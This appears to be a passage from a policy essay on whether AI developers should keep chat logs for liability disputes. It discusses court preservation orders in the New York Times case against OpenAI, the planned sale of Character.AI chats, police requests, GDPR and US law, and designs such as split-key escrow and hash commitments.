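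One possible remedy is to limit how plaintiffs can use the records. American federal courts already exclude evidence that a company improved its product after an accident when the plaintiff offers it to prove that the product was defective, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Lawmakers could protect routine safety monitoring in the same way. But a rule that kept the flags in *Raine* from the jury would take away some of the family's best evidence, and it would protect companies that ignored such flags as much as those that acted on them.

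Ramakrishnan prefers regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or credibly neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce risks. He would also let a plaintiff reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behavior closely resembles a deliberate wrong or clearly defeats legitimate expectations of safety. The developer would then need logs to explain what happened, so keeping none would increase its risk of liability.

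Under the rule for cars, a carmaker that fits a recorder must record a set list of data, including speed, even if the data might embarrass the company. The data belongs to the car's owner. In *Benavides*, however, the most important data was outside that list and on Tesla's servers. A similar rule for AI would help the pharmacy's patient only if its list included the time a pharmacist confirmed the dose.

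## Privacy and surveillance costs of keeping the records

A log complete enough to settle the pharmacy patient's case would also contain the prescriptions of every other customer the chain served that night. None of these customers has a contract with the developer, and most would not know its name. The loan applicant is in the same position. She gave her salary, debts and employment history to the lender, which passed them to a developer she had probably never heard of.

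The log also contains the lender's confidential information. The lender's system prompt includes its lending criteria, which a competitor would like to see and a dishonest applicant could exploit.

### The chats OpenAI had to keep

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's stored answers to see how often the chatbot reproduced their work. Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting some chats on its normal schedule and others at users' request.

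In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said it would do either. Wang's *Order* (2025) then directed it to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

The order covered deployers as well as consumers. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it applied to API customers without a zero data retention agreement. If the lender had been one of them that summer, OpenAI would have kept its applicants' files past the usual 30 days because of a copyright dispute between other companies. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their data. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes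 about AI, thought paying API customers might move to developers whose retention promises no court had overridden.

OpenAI's general preservation duty ended by agreement on 26 September 2025. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI kept storing the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 listed websites, most of them apparently news sites. This replaced a hold on almost all users with a hold on particular accounts. A developer could likewise place a hold on the lender's account as soon as it expected a dispute.

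#### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted older chats and first demanded 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that they later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI drew the 20 million at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and left out business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

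In October 2025 OpenAI changed its mind and proposed to hand over only the chats that a keyword search connected to the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her ruling on 5 January 2026. A chat that quotes no article can still help show whether people use ChatGPT instead of a newspaper, which bears on OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere", but he thought the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting the use of the chats were protection enough. He also distinguished ChatGPT's users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

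That last reason doesn't apply well to the loan applicant. She submitted her file to the lender and may not have known an AI model would read it. A court could still order the developer to produce the file under the other safeguards, but it could hardly say she had chosen to confide in the developer.

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* reproduces a filing in which OpenAI argued that its users had "no stake in this case" and no opportunity to defend their information. OpenAI had its own reasons to resist handing over the chats. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Law that its reaction was reasonable as public relations but not as law, though he later filed a brief supporting fair use for AI training (*OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). But OpenAI's point about absent users holds for anyone whose data is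 in a deployer's log, because the judge hears only from the companies.

Removing identifying details can also make records less useful as evidence. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging in News Plaintiffs (2026) that it had deleted or compressed billions of chats and redacted the 20 million so heavily that they became "unusable". OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI had earlier doubted that redaction protects people. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) cites a 2010 article by the law professor Paul Ohm, which explains how outsiders can identify people by combining "anonymous" records with other data.

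Removing identifying details from a file could weaken it as evidence without fully protecting the person's privacy. If a developer removed a loan applicant's name, employer and dates, nobody could prove that the file was hers. But a colleague might still recognise her if the file said that she was a midwife in a small town who had taken maternity leave that spring.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). At the start of November, the publishers and OpenAI were still waiting for a ruling on fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). The sanctions motion also appears to be undecided.

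### The plan to auction Character.AI's chats

Stored chats can also reach strangers through a sale. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. The company had stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

On 24 November, 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject the plan for an auction on 1 December, warning that it would put private chats in an anonymous buyer's hands. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), a blog's summary of the California attorney general's statement, the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It included chats linked to users' profiles, IP addresses, and the risk scores that Character.AI had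 given to users it flagged. Some people had shared personal thoughts with characters posing as therapists or doctors. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information". Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder the company had disclosed was formed a day before Character.AI picked it.

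The risk scores are the part of this archive most like a misuse record. A developer creates such scores to enforce its rules, and many of them may be wrong. A buyer would get each label without the threshold or classifier version that produced it, or any note of what a reviewer thought.

US bankruptcy law gives consumers some protection when a bankrupt company's privacy policy bars it from transferring their information. A sale of the information must be consistent with the policy, or the court must approve it after appointing a privacy ombudsman. But the rule covers only information that people gave the bankrupt company to get something for personal use. If the lender's AI developer went bankrupt, the applicant's file would probably not be covered, because she gave her information to the lender.

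### Police demands and the pressure to report

Police and other agencies now regularly request chat records. The figures below come from the developers' own reports. A content request is for prompts or answers, and a non-content request covers details such as a user's name and email address.

| Developer and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
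| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

So far, civil litigation has threatened the privacy of chat logs more than content requests have. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data on 84 accounts in response to content requests, while a single copyright case exposed 20 million conversations to the other side's lawyers and experts. Content requests to OpenAI grew about elevenfold in eighteen months but remain few for a service with over a billion weekly users.

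Anthropic tells agencies to ask its customer directly where possible. A detective investigating the lender would therefore normally ask the lender first, so the lender would know about the demand and could challenge it.

#### Tumbler Ridge

Developers also face pressure to go to the police themselves. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) summarises The Guardian's account of the main case. In June 2025 OpenAI's safety team flagged a user over conversations about gun violence, but the company did not alert the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, aged 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and took her own life.

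The province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, it alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended contacting the police. Witnesses to the shooting had filed 30 lawsuits a few weeks earlier, after mediation broke down (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

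If the allegation about staff is right, people at OpenAI had looked at the conversations and judged them dangerous, so the company had more than a classifier's score. Reporting a case like that is easier to defend than routinely reporting every automated flag. If software wrongly flagged one weekly user in 100,000 as planning an attack, a service with a billion weekly users that reported every flag would send the police 10,000 mistaken reports a week, about novelists, gamers and people describing their nightmares. Trained reviewers could remove most of them, but only by reading private conversations.

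Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI gives user data to governments only if it has received a valid legal demand or honestly believes that someone is in urgent danger of being killed or badly hurt. US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, although they have no general duty to search for it. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026.

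If the Tumbler Ridge messages had come through a deployer's app, OpenAI might have had only a hashed code for the user. In that case, the police would have had to ask the deployer who she was, and OpenAI's report would also have revealed the deployer's business to them.

### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to collect only the personal data its purpose requires (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation).

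When the developer answers the lender's requests, it normally acts as a processor, a company that handles personal data on another's instructions. If it keeps the same file to protect itself against the lender, it is pursuing its own purpose and needs its own legal ground, most likely legitimate interests. To rely on that ground, the developer must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the applicant's rights do not outweigh it. Preventing abuse is a recognised interest, but a developer that could protect itself with metadata would struggle to show that it needed to keep details of the applicant's debts.

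Under the regulation's exceptions for legal claims, a company may refuse to erase data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend a claim, and may use sensitive data such as health information for the same purpose. Once the applicant's lawyer had written, the developer could keep her file even if she asked for its deletion. These exceptions are much harder to apply to people who have not complained. In guidelines on a parallel exception, for sending data abroad, the European Data Protection Board rejected the "mere possibility" of future proceedings as a justification. A developer that kept every applicant's file because one of them might sue would be relying on that possibility.

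In the United States, the main federal statute on content held by service providers is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It lets a provider look at content on its own service but generally bars the provider from giving that content to anyone else without consent, with exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the provider's own rights or property. Police usually need a warrant for content, but a subpoena is enough for basic account details.

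Congress wrote the act long before chatbots existed, and it may not cover them fully. It covers a company that processes data for customers only if the company has no authority to access the content for any other purpose. A developer that reads customers' text to enforce its usage policy may fail that condition. In 2024 a California appeals court accepted a similar argument against Snap and Meta, and the state's supreme court then agreed to review the case.

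Where the act does apply, it gives the applicant little control, because the lender is the developer's customer and can consent to the disclosure of her file.

### "Keep everything in case of a dispute"

The case for storing all content is that any request may end in a dispute, nobody can tell which one will, the content would settle the dispute, and keeping it on a locked server does no harm.

Very few requests end in a dispute, though any of them could. Suppose the lender screens 1,000 applications a day, one in 50,000 leads to a lawsuit, and claims can be brought for three years. The developer would have to hold more than a million people's files to have the records for about 22 disputes.

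The developer could pick out some of those files in advance if the lender passed on every complaint it received. It could then save them and delete the rest on schedule. This fails when a complaint arrives after the deletion, as the loan applicant's did by almost three months, so late complaints are the best argument for long retention.

The text of prompts and outputs settles some disputes but not others. In xAI's suit against a Grok user, the rewritten prompts are most of the evidence. In the lender's case, the developer needs to prove that the review was missing, but the text would show only the model's mistake.

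The claim that stored content does no harm is the weakest. OpenAI told users it would erase deleted chats within 30 days, but a court overrode that promise. Character.AI's policy against selling personal information did not keep its users' chats out of the planned sale. Both companies probably meant what they said, but a developer can't guarantee what a future judge or creditor will do.

Because late complaints are a problem, someone needs to keep the text for longer than a month, though it doesn't have to be the developer.

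### Designs that store less

| Design | What the developer holds | What it loses as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Account, time, size, model version | What the customer asked and what the model answered |
| Longer retention for flagged content only | The text that a classifier or reviewer singled out | Everything that looked harmless, including the loan files |
| Aggregate analysis | Descriptions of large groups of conversations | Any single conversation |
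| Content sealed under two keys | Text that it can't open alone | The text, if the other keyholder refuses or loses its key |
| Deployer keeps the text, developer keeps its hash | A code that only the exact text reproduces | The text, if the deployer loses or withholds it |

A developer can limit the privacy cost by keeping only metadata. Proton VPN, a service that hides its users' internet addresses, goes further and keeps no connection logs, so it refused all 47 legally binding requests for user information in the first half of 2026, according to CyberInsider (2026). That works for a company that never expects to accuse its customers, but a developer needs at least bills and account records. Those were enough for Microsoft to act against the Israeli defence ministry without opening the ministry's files.

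Several developers already keep flagged text longer than other text. Most people lose no privacy as a result, but someone whose innocent message is flagged loses the most, and she usually won't know.

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for analyzing conversations in aggregate. A model extracts a few features from each conversation, such as its topic, and the software groups similar conversations. Another model writes a description of each group and leaves out private details. Clio drops groups with too few users and checks the descriptions again before an analyst sees them. It can find patterns that a single conversation wouldn't reveal, such as many accounts sending near-identical prompts to produce spam.

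A developer could learn from Clio that many customers use its model to write loan refusals, but not what happened to a particular applicant. Clio's group description would still be evidence in that applicant's case, because a developer that had read it could hardly claim that automated refusals were unforeseeable.

The developer encrypts the content with a random key, splits the key into two shares and destroys the key. Suppose the key is 1011. The software picks a random first share, 0110, and compares it with the key digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. This gives the second share, 1101. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back 1011, but with only one share, every four-digit key is equally likely. Real keys are much longer, usually 128 or 256 digits.

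An independent escrow company could hold the second share of the key and release it only on a court order or with both companies' consent. It could also enforce the retention period by destroying its share on schedule, which would make the text unreadable even if the developer kept a copy. A judge could still order both holders to cooperate, and a careless escrow company could destroy the evidence. The lender would be a poor second keyholder because it could block access whenever the text was embarrassing. OpenAI accepted that weakness in the version of its zero-retention system in which only customers hold the keys.

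### The lender keeps the text, the developer keeps the hash

In the last design in the table, the lender's archive replaces the developer's content log. When the model answers at 14:02 on 20 September, the developer's server takes the system prompt, the applicant's file and the answer, adds a long random number to each to guard against guessing, and hashes each one separately. The server sends the lender the random numbers and a signed copy of the hashes, then deletes its copies of the numbers. The developer keeps the hashes with the time, account and model version, and deletes the text after 30 days. The lender stores the exact text and the numbers for, say, three years.

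The applicant's lawyer writes on 15 January. The developer no longer has her file, so it gives the lender the response identifier and asks for the three texts. If the lender produces them and the hashes match, both companies and the court know what the model received and returned. If the lender softened its system prompt after the response, the hashes won't match.

A hash mismatch doesn't prove forgery, because the hash would also change if the lender's archive had dropped a space at the end of the file or converted its characters to another format. The lender should therefore recompute each hash on the day it stores the text, while the developer can still supply the original.

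The lender might produce the file and the answer, which reveal the model's mistake, but withhold the system prompt if the prompt told the model that its answer would go straight to the applicant. If a single hash covered the whole exchange, the lender would have to produce all of it or none. Hashing the three texts separately would let the lender keep its lending criteria private in an ordinary dispute and let the developer identify exactly what was missing.

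The system prompt's hash can be useful even when nobody can read the prompt. If the server uses the same random number for all of the lender's prompts, an unchanged prompt always gives the same hash. If the hash changed on 3 September, the developer would know that the lender had edited the prompt 17 days before the refusal. The developer could then ask about the edit, which might be only a corrected spelling.

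#### If the lender refuses

Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but the hash shows that the exchange existed, so the lender can't claim there was nothing to keep. The contract can also discourage the lender from withholding the text. It might give the lender 14 days to produce text that matches the hash, and otherwise let an arbitrator assume that the missing text supports the developer.

Such a clause also makes a refusal stronger evidence of misuse, because an honest lender has less reason to refuse. Suppose, as before, that misuse is 50 per cent likely and that 90 per cent of lenders that misused the system would withhold the text. If the clause and the daily check reduced the share of honest lenders that fail to produce the text from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, a failure to produce it would raise the probability of misuse to about 98 per cent instead of 90. Some honest lenders'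 archives would still fail, so the arbitrator should let the lender explain the loss.

The clause binds only the two companies. In the applicant's own suit, either she or the developer could subpoena the text from the lender. Ordinarily the lender would want the model's mistake to be revealed. But if it had promised to cover the developer's losses, it would have to pay if she won, so both companies would benefit if the file were missing. The hash would help her show that the file had existed, and a court could punish the lender if it had destroyed the file while expecting a lawsuit. If the lender had lost it innocently, she would have only her own copy of the application, which might differ from what the lender sent to the model.

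This design doesn't suit every customer. A laboratory copying a model would never hand over its archive, and the developer can't search hashes for hundreds of slightly altered prompts, so it would still need to read content during the first 30 days to find such attacks. A lender's files pose little risk of this kind, and under this design only the lender would keep the details of the applicant's debts.
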